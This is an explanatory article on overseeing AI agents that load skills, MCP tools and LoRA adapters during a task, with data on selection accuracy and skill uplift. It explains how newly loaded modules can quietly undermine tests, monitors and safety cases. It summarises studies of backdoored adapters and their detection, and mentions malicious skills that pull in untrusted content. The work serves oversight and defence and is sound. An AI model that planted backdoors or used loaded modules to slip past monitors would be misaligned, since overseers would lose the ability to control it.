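# Oversight of AI agents that load new skills and tools at runtime

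## What loadable modules are and how an agent loads them

An AI agent consists of a language model and software that acts on the model's output. The model generates text, including commands to open a file, run a program or look up an address. The software runs each command and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. Developers can choose an agent's instructions and tools before launch, but many agents can now also load new ones during a task from folders of instructions, remote servers or small files of extra model weights. This makes oversight harder because an agent may act with instructions and tools it didn't have when people tested it.

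A module is anything an agent can load at runtime that changes what it can do or how it acts. Skills, tools and weight adapters are all modules, but they load in different ways.

### The composed system

The system that acts in the world is composed of four parts. The base model is the trained language model by itself, with fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) and no modules. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls, enforces permissions and manages the context, which is the text the model receives as input at each step. The loaded set is the modules in use at a given moment. The environment is everything the agent's commands can reach, such as files, accounts and websites.

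Loading a module changes the loaded set but not the base model's weights, and it usually leaves the harness and the environment unchanged too. The quick reference in stuffbucket's *Agent Skills Specification* lists an optional field, `allowed-tools`, in which a skill's author names pre-approved tools. A harness that honours the field may run those tools without asking the user, so loading the skill would also loosen permissions. Using a module can change the environment, since a script may write files that remain after the task ends. Modules also depend on the harness and the environment. According to Anthropic's *Skills overview*, skills in the company's products require code execution, so the same folder can be useful on one platform and useless on another.

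For example, an office assistant at a medium-sized company might use a base model from an outside vendor and a harness run by the company's IT staff. Its environment includes an internet connection and a shared drive with contracts, customer lists and the payroll. The module library, meaning all the modules the assistant could load, holds two skills. One finds and reads files on the shared drive. The other sends data over the network, for instance to place an order through a supplier's website. The harness gives the assistant no other way to reach the drive or the network. Four loaded sets are possible: no skills, the file reader alone, the sender alone, or both together. With the file reader alone, the assistant can summarise the payroll but cannot send it anywhere. With the sender alone, it can send only what a user has typed or pasted. With both, it can read the payroll and send it outside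 the company in a single task, even though nobody has changed the base model.

### How an agent loads a skill

The AI company Anthropic launched skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. A skill is a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md, plus optional scripts and reference files. SKILL.md opens with a name (at most 64 characters) and a description of what the skill does and when to use it (at most 1,024 characters). The instructions follow, and the quick reference recommends keeping them under 500 lines.

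An agent does not take in the whole folder at once. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains the staged loading, which the company calls progressive disclosure, with a skill for filling in PDF forms:

1. At startup the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. The PDF skill takes up a few lines there, like every other skill.
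2. A user asks for help with a form. If the model's output selects the PDF skill as relevant, the model issues an ordinary command to read SKILL.md, and the full text enters the context.
3. SKILL.md mentions two further files, `reference.md` and `forms.md`. The task involves a form, so the model reads `forms.md`. It can leave `reference.md` unopened.
4. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts all the fields from a PDF form. The model issues a command to run it. Neither the script nor the PDF has to enter the context, and the model can work from the output.

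The main advantage is economy. An agent can have many skills installed and pay only for their descriptions until it needs one, and Anthropic calls the amount of material that a skill can hold "effectively unbounded". (A very large library strains even this, and then the agent needs some form of search.)

Staged loading matters to anyone checking the agent, because an installed skill may never be loaded. The agent uses a short description, written by the skill's author, to decide whether to load it, and two runs of the same task can load different files. In the last step, the agent may run code that the model has never read, in which case a reviewer who later reads the context would find the command and its output but not the program itself. Anthropic argues for scripts on the grounds that code is deterministic and therefore repeatable. That is a fair reason to prefer a script to instructions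 that the model interprets afresh each time, but it is weaker for a script that fetches something from the internet, because the result then depends on what the source returns that day. Anthropic also tells users to look out for skills that connect to untrusted outside sources, which is one way a malicious skill can do harm.

Researchers sometimes use "skill" to mean more than this folder format. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C determines whether the skill applies, given the agent's observations and goal. π is the policy, which maps observations and history to the next action or to another skill. T determines when the skill has finished, and R is the interface through which an agent or another program calls it. The policy can be prose, code, a trained controller or a mixture. In a SKILL.md folder, the description serves as C, and the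 instructions and scripts make up π. The stopping condition, T, is usually in the prose, if the author wrote one.

Jiang and colleagues' definition helps separate skills from tools. They define a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it. In the office assistant, a function that returns the contents of one file is a tool. The folder that covers when to search the drive, which files to open and when to stop is a skill, and using it involves calling the tool. They also distinguish skills from plans, which an agent makes once and discards, and from stored memories, which record what happened rather than how to do something.

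### Tools that arrive from a server

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's own machine or on another company's. The client is the part of the harness that communicates with the server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the client first requests a list of tools, and the server returns a definition of each one: a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the inputs. A weather tool might be named `get_weather` and have a one-line description and one required input, a location. The model can then generate a call that includes a location, which the client forwards to the server. The program behind the tool stays on the server, which runs it and returns the result to be added to the context.

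Until July 2026, a server could change its list of tools in response to what the agent had just done. In *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, Alexander (2026) gives the example of a database server that at first offers `connect_database`, then adds `query` and `list_tables` once the agent has called it. Alexander objected to this mostly because it was inefficient. If any list might depend on the history of one connection, no client can safely reuse a list, and a system that starts many sub-agents has to fetch every server's list again for each of them.

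The revision of 28 July 2026 prohibits this practice. A server's list may still change over time, but it must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. The database server now has to show all three tools from the start and refuse any query without a valid connection identifier. The change was made for caching, but it should also help testers, because a tester and a user with the same permissions who ask at the same time should get the same list. But a list can still change when the operator deploys a new version of the server or when a user's permissions change, and servers that have not adopted the revision can continue as before.

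Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a server may notify a client of changes to a list only if the client has asked for such notices. The client then fetches the list again. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) change log for July, each list now also carries a freshness time, a hint about how long a client can keep its copy; the weather example uses five minutes. Some clients have been slow to act even on the notices. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the code editor Cursor, one contributor described servers that reveal most of their tools only after a login or an opt-in, and complained that the client never shows those tools unless it handles the notice properly.

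A tool can also change while keeping its name. The developer documentation for the Model Context Protocol includes code in which a running server changes a reporting tool's description to "Run the weekly report and email it". That change triggers a notice to the client. But if the operator rewrites the program behind a tool without changing its definition, the tool list stays the same and the client gets no notice through the protocol.

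### Weight adapters

A weight adapter alters the model's computation directly, with no text for the model to read. The most common type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. A LoRA adapter leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes (W + BA)x. If W is 2,048 by 2,048 and the adapter has rank 16, then B is 2,048 by 16 and A is 16 by 2,048. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, 1.6% of the roughly 4.2 million in W, so adapters take little storage and are quick to swap. vLLM is a program for running language models on servers. Its documentation page *LoRA Adapters* describes how an operator can load an adapter, remove it, or replace it with new weights under the same name while the server is running. The developers warn against using this feature in production outside an isolated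 and fully trusted environment.

People can't read an adapter the way they can read a SKILL.md file. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) planted backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret phrase in the prompt sets off) in 48 adapters for a small model. A language model that read a one-page summary of each weight change flagged none of them. It flagged 41 when it read a comparison of the small model's outputs on six example tasks, run before and after the change. Statistical screening of the weights can do much better than reading summaries. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 20 statistics per adapter, and it separated 50 clean from 50 poisoned test adapters without error in each of three model families. But the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger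 as the training examples, and the study assumed an attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector. A "clean" result also doesn't show what the adapter does to the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people can download adapters and use them immediately, with no institution reviewing them first.

### How many modules are in circulation

Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) reports that by 22 October 2026 developers had published 1 million skills and users had installed skills nearly 280 million times. More than 70 agent platforms supported the format, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Jones's *Agent Skills* links the skill and install counts to skills.sh, a public registry from which people install skills, and to a period of only seven months. An earlier, undated count in Vercel's *Skills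 Night* was over 69,000 skills and 2 million installs, so the number of skills grew about 14-fold between the two counts and the number of installs about 140-fold.

These counts of listings and installs do not measure how often agents load skills in real work. An install may add only a description to the system prompt. Public registries also miss companies' private libraries, such as the internal marketplace that Jones mentions, where engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills. For MCP, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers a year after the protocol's launch. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release announcement.

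### What evaluations, monitors and safety cases assume

An evaluation runs a system on a set of tasks and scores the results. Some evaluations measure capability, which is what the system can do when it tries. Others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do, including when it refuses or asks first. Both kinds of score describe the composed system that was tested. Applying a score to a deployed agent assumes that the deployed system is the same in every respect that affects the score. Suppose the company tests its office assistant on 200 requests with only the file reader loaded, and the assistant sends no payroll data outside the company. That result is correct, but it provides almost no evidence about the assistant with both skills, because the tested system had no way to send anything.

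A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's actions during use and can flag or stop them. The simplest monitor is an employee who approves each action, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Automated monitors generally check actions against fixed rules or a record of past behaviour. The first method depends on whoever wrote the rules having foreseen the actions now available to the agent, and the second depends on normal activity staying the same. For example, a monitor that learned the office assistant's habits when the assistant only read files has no record of legitimate supplier orders.

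A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with tests, design documents or operating records. For the office assistant, the main claim might be that payroll data stays inside the company. The argument would be that the assistant has no means of sending data out, and the evidence would be a list of its modules and the harness's permission settings. While the file reader is the only skill, this argument is stronger than any number of test runs because it rests on what the assistant can do, not on how it behaved in tests. But it depends on the module list staying accurate and on the use and environment staying as the case describes them. A safety case that cites evaluations or monitors as evidence also depends on their assumptions. Once the assistant loads the sender, the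 premise that it can't send data out is false, even though none of the documents in the safety case have changed.

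## How an agent picks modules from a large library

Whether the office assistant loads the sender depends on how it picks modules. With two skills, both descriptions are in the system prompt, and the model chooses between them. But Tian and Guan (2026) estimate in *Toollery* that a prompt with the specifications of about 79,000 modules would take 43 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) for every request. A large library therefore needs a search step, which can also return the wrong modules.

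### From a request to a loaded module

Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documents one such search feature. Suppose a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. At first, the context holds only the search tool and perhaps a few frequently used tools. The model turns the request into a query, such as "weather". The search compares the query with the names, descriptions and inputs of up to 10,000 other tools and returns five matches unless the model requests more. The full definitions of those tools then enter the context, and the model calls one or searches again.

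Search programs rank descriptions in two main ways. Keyword search looks for the query's words in each description. BM25, a standard formula for this, gives more weight to words that are rare in the library. Embedding search uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. It scores each description by the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for scientific problems that ranks tools this way and retrieves the top three for each step. If the best score falls below a threshold, the agent writes a new tool and adds it to the library.

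The agent can fail at either stage. The search can leave the right module off the short list, and the model then can't choose it without searching again. Even when the right module is on the list, the model can pick another one or none at all.

### Why accuracy falls as the library grows

Suppose a library holds N modules, and a task needs exactly one of them. The other N − 1 are distractors. The search gives every module a score, and it succeeds if the right module scores highest. Let f_r(s) be the probability density of the right module's score, and let F_n(s) be the probability that a single distractor scores below s. If the right module scores s and the distractors' scores are independent of one another, the chance that all of them fall below s is F_n(s) multiplied by itself N − 1 times. Averaging over the possible values of s gives

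P(success) = ∫ f_r(s) · F_n(s)^(N−1) ds

F_n(s) is at most 1, so raising it to a higher power never increases the result. In the simplest case, the right module has the same chance of beating each distractor on every request. If that chance is 0.9999, the integral reduces to 0.9999^(N−1), which gives a success rate of only 37% with 10,000 modules.

The same average chance can also produce a very different curve. Suppose the right module beats every distractor on 99% of requests, and on the other 1%, which are vaguely worded, it has a 0.99 chance of beating each one. The average chance of beating a distractor is still 0.9999.

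| Modules in the library | Success if all requests are alike | Success if 1% of requests are vague |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

In the second case, vague requests fail almost every time once the library is large, and other requests are unaffected. So a tester can't reliably predict how often an agent will pick the right module from a large library by measuring how often that module beats a single distractor and raising that rate to the power of the number of distractors.

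The integral accounts for vague requests, which have a low s, but not for distractors that resemble one another or the right module. It assumes that distractors are independent, so it treats the 10,000th module as one more random draw. In practice, that module may be a near-copy of the one the task needs, or have nothing to do with it. Similarity among modules also affects how much a short list helps. If all requests are alike and the library has 10,000 modules, about one distractor on average outranks the right module, and under independence the right module still makes the top five 99.6% of the time. Five near-copies that outrank it together would push it off the list.

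In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) tested how similarly described skills affect selection. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, received a full list of made-up skills and had to name one. With 20 distinct skills, both models chose correctly every time. Accuracy fell by 18–30% when the 20 entries were instead 10 skills plus, for each, another skill with a similar description but a different function. With two such similar skills added for each of the 10, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

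In a separate test, Li built libraries by drawing skills at random from a pool of 200. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to 20 skills and fell to about 20% at 200. Li calls this a phase transition, but the fitted curve is smooth, and Li also describes a steady decline beyond 30 skills. The pool had only 40 categories with five skills in each, so larger libraries contained more skills that resembled each other. They also made the prompt longer. The models did much worse with large lists of this kind, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

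### Measurements on large libraries

*Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolRet, a benchmark that mainly tests the search stage. It draws 7,615 tasks and 43,215 tools from more than 30 existing datasets. The best search model scored 33.83 out of 100 on nDCG@10, a measure that rewards placing the right tools near the top of the first ten results. BM25, a keyword search method, put every needed tool in its top ten on only about 22% of tasks. Part of the reason is that people don't phrase requests the way developers phrase documentation. Word overlap between a query and its correct results, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.06 in ToolRet and between 0.11 and 0.34 in conventional search benchmarks. In a pilot experiment on another benchmark, agents completed substantially fewer tasks with the tools that a search returned than with a hand-picked set. Training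 search models on over 200,000 examples of tool retrieval improved both the search and the agents' results.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, come closest to measuring the effect of size on real tools. They trained small models to search a library in up to eight rounds, with five results per round. The training rewards a search that finds a needed tool for the first time, and it rewards the final choice only if the searches have turned up every needed tool. The score is F1, which combines the share of chosen tools that were right with the share of right tools that the model chose. An exact match means that the model chose all the right tools and no others. These are the results for a model with 4 billion weights, Qwen3-4B:

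| Tools in the library | F1 before training | F1 after training | Exact match after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.573 | 0.700 | 0.478 |
| 8,000 | 0.520 | 0.651 | 0.429 |
| 16,000 | 0.408 | 0.531 | 0.316 |

Training improved F1 at every library size, but scores still fell as the library grew. The trained model's F1 dropped by 0.05 with the first doubling and by 0.12 with the second. Much larger models did only slightly better at 16,000 tools. GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 0.569 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.560, with exact matches on about a third of tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

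Some of these errors may be harmless. In one example from Dai and colleagues, a user wants to go diving in Thailand and stay somewhere luxurious. The first search finds a tool for dive sites but nothing for lodging, and the second returns two Airbnb tools from different packages, both named `get_top_tier_stays_filter`. The benchmark counts one as correct, but the other might have served the user equally well. The difference can still matter for oversight, because two tools with the same function can come from different developers and send the user's data to different places.

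The study also measures searching and choosing separately. Before training, the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-7B found 72% of the needed tools in its searches, but its final answers included only 11% of them. After training, it found slightly fewer, 68%, but its answers included 51%. Raising the number of results per search from 5 to 20 increased the trained 4-billion-weight model's F1 from 0.531 to 0.540, but at 40 results it fell to 0.412. Extra results can include a tool that a shorter list would have missed, but they also give the model more unneeded tools to reject.

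Better descriptions can greatly improve the search stage. Tian and Guan had a language model write three plausible user requests for each module in advance, from its specification alone. They discarded any request that didn't let a model pick out the original module from among eight random others. The search then compared a user's request with these invented requests as well as with the specification. On the library of about 79,000 modules, a BM25 search of the specifications alone put every needed module in the top ten for 41% of requests. Adding the invented requests raised this to 85%. The test had only 75 requests, but the 95% interval for the gain of 44 percentage points runs from 34 to 55. At this scale, the test measured only which modules reached the short list, not which ones a model then chose.

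The same method did much worse on a far smaller library. Tian and Guan also tested it on 3,396 real requests to a car's voice assistant, which had 220 tools and needed two or three of them for each request. The top ten contained every needed tool for only 38% of requests, and the final model chose exactly the right set for 27%. So a library of 220 tools can be harder to search than one of 79,000, depending on what people ask for and how the descriptions overlap.

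A safe library size is hard to name. *SkillCoach* (2026) defines a "degradation boundary" as the first size at which the F1 score for selecting skills falls at least 0.10 below its value without distractors and doesn't recover at larger sizes. This number is useful for testers to report, but it applies only to the library and search method they tested. A survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), lists four factors that affect where the drop occurs: the quality of the search, the length of the skill descriptions, how distinct the skills are, and whether the search covers the skills' full text.

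Some of the clearest public figures for commercial agents come from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, published in late 2025. It describes a setup with five servers and 58 tools, whose definitions took up about 55,000 tokens before any work began. In another example, with more than 50 tools, loading tools through search cut the token total by about 85%. Search also raised accuracy on the company's internal tests with large libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points because it had fewer errors to remove. Search eliminated about half of Opus 4's errors and about two fifths of Opus 4.5's. Anthropic published no details of the tasks, so it is unclear how far these figures apply to other libraries. The company warns in its current documentation that Claude picks tools less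 accurately once more than 30–50 are available without search.

### Failing to select a skill and failing to follow it

An agent that does a task wrongly may never have loaded the relevant skill, or may have loaded it and ignored it. A test that scores only the final result doesn't distinguish these failures. *SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores them separately. Its benchmark of 79 real skills and 177 tasks records whether the agent opens the right skill (trigger), how much of the prescribed procedure it follows (compliance) and whether it avoids what the skill forbids (boundary). The researchers kept only skills with requirements that a strong model wouldn't meet without reading the skill. They ran eight models in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

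In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill on 97% of tasks and GLM-5.1 on only 32%. Once GLM-5.1 had opened a skill, its compliance score was 0.638, level with the best of the eight models, so its weakness was in recognising that a skill applied. In Codex, with the same skills, GLM-5.1 opened the right one on 71% of tasks, so a rate measured in one harness doesn't carry over to another. No model followed skills closely. Even counting only runs in which the agent had opened the skill, the highest compliance score in either harness was 0.638.

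The researchers then ran paired tests in Codex that differed only in how the skill reached the model. In the native version, the skill loaded in stages as usual, so the model had to open the file to read the instructions. In the preloaded version, the whole skill was in the prompt from the start. Preloading raised the trigger rate, especially for models that had often missed skills in the native version and for skills with abstract names, such as `tdd`. It did little for skills whose names were full of keywords. When a model triggered the skill in both versions, its scores were nearly the same. This suggests that preloading mainly helps the model recognise that the skill is relevant, and does little to help it follow the instructions.

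That inference has a gap, because the comparison of matched pairs leaves out every task on which the model missed the skill in the native version. Those tasks may be harder, and the model might also have followed the skill less well on them. Still, the result suggests that a test that preloads skills can fairly measure how an agent follows a skill but greatly overstate how often the agent will use it.

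Han and colleagues also varied the library from 1 to 30 skills in Claude Code, with randomly chosen distractors. Most of the decline came between 1 and 10 skills, with little change after that. Agents rarely opened the wrong skill; they usually opened none. Li's models could not fail this way because the prompt included an instruction to answer with a skill. Li used far more skills and, in one experiment, deliberate near-copies. An agent that opens no skill may still finish the task, so the omission is easy to miss. If the office assistant did not open a skill that required removing bank details before sharing a payroll file, it would work without that rule.

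Agents also open skills that they don't need. The researchers wrote 53 tasks that matched a skill's topic but didn't call for its procedure, and tested six models on them. The models that used skills best on ordinary tasks tended to open unneeded ones more often, though six models are too few to establish a general trade-off. Most of the unneeded loading happened on requests for documents whose subject matched the skill's. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent has loaded only the skills a task requires.

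### How one new module changes what else loads

Which modules an agent loads depends first on how their descriptions are worded. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports experiments in which small edits to a tool's description substantially changed how often models chose it over other suitable tools. The edits included adding assertive phrases, a claim that the tool is actively maintained, and usage examples, none of which changes what the tool does. A developer can therefore change how often other people's agents pick a module by rewriting a sentence of its description, and competitors can do the same with theirs.

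How a new module affects the others depends on how the harness presents them. With embedding search, a new module doesn't change existing scores, but it can push another module off the short list. BM25 can also reorder the existing modules, because it gives more weight to words that appear in fewer descriptions. Suppose a user asks for a "payroll report", and one skill's description contains "payroll" while another's contains "report". If the company installs a new skill whose description also contains "report", that word counts for less, so the payroll skill can overtake the other one. This can happen even if the new skill doesn't make the short list.

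When an agent picks skills from a listing in its prompt, some descriptions may be missing. According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code lists the name of every skill available to the model but by default limits the whole listing to 1% of the model's context window. When the listing is too long, the harness removes descriptions, starting with the skills that the agent has used least. Installing one more skill can therefore remove the description that the model would have used to recognise another. Skills for emergencies are rarely used, so they are among the most likely to lose their descriptions. Two employees with identical libraries can also get different listings because they have used different skills.

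The harness's rules also change between versions. In December 2025, the blog post *claude code skills not triggering* (2025) described a version of Claude Code that left skills out of the prompt entirely, without warning, once the listing passed 15,000 characters. The prompt also prohibited the model from using unlisted skills. The current version keeps the skills' names and writes a warning to a debug log.

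The library may change during a task. Claude Code picks up most new or edited skills without a restart, and when the agent first reads a file in a subfolder, any skills stored there become available. A tester who copies the list of skills at the start of a session could miss some that the agent later uses.

So a test result needs a record of what was loaded. The names of the loaded modules are the minimum. To repeat the test or explain a difference, a tester also needs:

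- the whole library, with the exact text of each description, since modules that never load can still affect the choice
- the listing as the model received it, after any shortening
- each search query and the results it returned, in order
- the files the agent opened and the tools it called
- the version and settings of the harness, and any usage history that it draws on

With Anthropic's tool search, some of this is already in the logs, because the response includes the query and the names of the tools returned. The documentation advises developers to monitor which tools Claude discovers so they can improve the tool descriptions, but a safety tester could use the same log. The log doesn't preserve the descriptions of tools the search didn't return, so the tester has to save those separately.

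Without such a record, a clean test result can be badly misleading. Suppose the company installs both of the office assistant's skills, runs 200 test requests and sees no payroll data sent outside. If the assistant loads the sender on 1% of requests, the test probably includes about two runs with it, and there is a 13% chance that it includes none.

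## How much a module adds to what an agent can do

A record of what an agent loaded doesn't show how much difference the module made. To find that out, researchers run the agent with and without it. Uplift is the change in an agent's success rate when testers add a module and hold everything else fixed. (In debates about dangerous technology, "uplift" usually means the help that an AI system gives a person. Here it means the help that a module gives an agent.)

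### The paired design

Suppose the company has 40 invoice-checking tasks for its office assistant and a new skill that explains its accounting rules. Testers run every task without the skill and then with it, keeping the base model, the harness, the files and the scoring the same. The assistant completes 12 tasks without the skill and 22 with it, so its success rate rises from 30% to 55%, and the uplift is 25 percentage points. If task i has success rate a_i without the module and b_i with it, the uplift over n tasks is

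U = (1/n) Σ (b_i − a_i)

The average can hide losses. Those 10 extra successes could be 14 tasks gained and 4 lost, which only a task-by-task comparison would show.

Using the same tasks in both conditions also makes the estimate more precise, because tasks that are hard in one condition tend to be hard in the other. If task scores have standard deviation σ in each condition and correlation ρ between conditions, the standard error of U is σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n), where n is the number of tasks per condition. With n = 87 and σ = 0.4, the standard error is 6.1 points if the conditions use unrelated sets of tasks (ρ = 0), and 3.3 points if they use the same tasks and ρ = 0.7.

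*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) shows how wide the uncertainty can be in a small test. On 40 tasks with three runs each, a small model succeeded 26.7% of the time without a skill (95% interval 15.8–38.3%) and 42.5% with one (30.8–54.2%). The intervals overlap, but both include the spread in difficulty among the tasks, so an interval for the difference itself is needed to judge whether the 15.8-point uplift is real. The success rate was only 29.2% with a structured rewrite of the skill text, so an uplift figure may apply only to the exact wording tested.

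A module can raise an agent's success rate without making the agent more capable. Refused tasks count as failures, so the rate can go up because the agent refuses less often.

Researchers were studying such additions before the skill format existed. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas, 2023) reviewed post-training enhancements, including tool use, prompting methods and the software scaffolding around a model. It converted each gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the enhancements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for an enhancement typically cost less than 1% of the original training. This common unit lets readers compare gains on different tasks, but it depends on estimates of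 how performance grows with compute. Recent studies of skills mostly report gains in percentage points, which are easier to measure but mean little unless the reader knows which tasks were tested.

### What SkillsBench measured

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest paired test of skills. Its 87 tasks cover eight domains and include analysing flood records and repairing a software build. Most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each task runs in a fresh container, an isolated copy of a small computer system, and a test script checks the output rather than a language model. The researchers accepted a task only after confirming that a reference solution passed every check.

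The researchers tested agents under three conditions. In the first, the agent gets only the task and its data. In the second, it also gets a folder of curated skills, which people wrote and reviewers checked. These skills load in stages as usual, and the task never names them. In the third, which the researchers tried with only three of their setups, the agent writes its own skills before attempting the task in a fresh session. The rules prohibit skills that contain a task's filenames, constants or expected outputs, because giving the agent the answer would make the test meaningless.

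The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times per task in each of the first two conditions, for 9,396 runs in all. Every combination did better with curated skills, but the uplift ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. This selection shows the range:

| Harness and model | Without skills | With curated skills | Uplift (points) | Runs that opened a task's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
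| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 92% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 99% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 90% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 54% |
| OpenHands, GLM 5.1 | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 76% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 | 84% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 46% |
| Average of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 73% |

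Jiang and colleagues and *When Skills Don't Help* (2026) still cite an average gain of 16.2 points from the benchmark's first version. The average has barely changed since then, but the result for self-written skills has worsened from a loss of 1.3 points to losses of 8 points or more.

Testers can't infer a model's uplift from its strength. In OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 41.1% without skills and gained 7.1 points with them, while GLM 5.1 scored 32.7% and gained 25.7. Testers also can't assume that uplift stays the same between versions of a model. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.7 gained 11.1 points and the newer Opus 4.8 gained 8.4. Because a higher starting score leaves less room to improve, Li and colleagues also report a normalised gain, which is the uplift divided by the failure rate without skills. For GPT-5.5 in OpenHands it is 15.8/48.5, so skills removed about a third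 of the failures.

In the two Gemini 3.1 Pro rows, the uplift seems to depend on whether the agent opens the skill. In OpenHands, it opened a task's skill in 141 of 261 runs and passed 68.7% of those. That leaves about 41 passes in the other 120 runs, or 34%, almost exactly the model's rate without skills. If skills made no difference in runs where the agent didn't open them, the 19-point average uplift corresponds to about 35 points in the runs where it did. This comparison is rough, because agents may open skills more often on certain kinds of task, but it suggests that a user who tells the agent which skill to use could see much more uplift than the published average. How often agents open skills doesn't explain every difference between harnesses, though. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of tasks with skills in Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, but it opened skills slightly less often in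 Claude Code.

### Where curated skills help and where they hurt

Natural science tasks gained the most, 28.8 points, and mathematics tasks the least, 9.7. Software engineering tasks gained 11.6. The researchers suggest that models' existing knowledge includes the standard methods of mathematics and software but not the specialised procedures of fields such as hydrology. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Agents without skills tried simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. The success rate rose to 68.5% with the curated skill, which specifies the distribution that US government hydrologists use and the function calls to fit it.

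Much of the average gain comes from a few tasks like this one. The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average and account for 7.7 of the 16.6 points. The other 77 tasks gained about 10 points on average. A company that installs a skill should expect the result to depend heavily on whether the model lacks some specific knowledge.

Agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest loss was 7.4 points, on two tasks, one about scheduling exam blocks and the other about detecting stolen data in network traffic. Each task has 54 runs per condition, so 7.4 points is four fewer successes, and several of the 13 tasks lost only one or two. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers compared runs of the same task with and without skills, they found plausible causes. Some skills led the agent to use a heavy optimisation procedure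 when a simple one would have worked. Others replaced a better method the agent used by default, or required a solver it couldn't debug. Averages over 18 combinations can also hide a large loss for one of them.

Tasks with one to three skills gained 18–19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7 points. Li and colleagues conclude that short, focused skills work better. That may be right, but the number and length of skills varied from task to task, so differences between the tasks could explain the pattern. A better test would vary the number of skills on the same task.

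SkillsBench probably overstates what an ordinary skill adds. Reviewers rejected tasks that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, and contributors had to confirm that their tasks were much easier with skills. On the researchers' 12-point quality scale, the benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 and public skills 6.2. Agents were also given only the relevant skills. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) cites a study in which the benefit became brittle when agents had to search 34,000 real skills. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites a benchmark on software repositories in which skills produced limited gains, and some losses where a skill conflicted with the project. SkillsBench also had no condition that supplied irrelevant text of the same length, so it doesn't fully separate the value of the instructions from the effect of a longer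 context.

An optimistic estimate is still useful for oversight, because finding out what an agent could do with good modules means testing it with good modules. MiniMax M2.7, one of the weakest models tested, passed 34.9% of tasks with skills, more than GLM 5.1 did without them. A ranking of base models can therefore change once people add skills.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

Agents did worse with skills they had written than with none. Scores fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 in Codex and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI. Curated skills had raised scores for the same three setups by 18 to 25 points.

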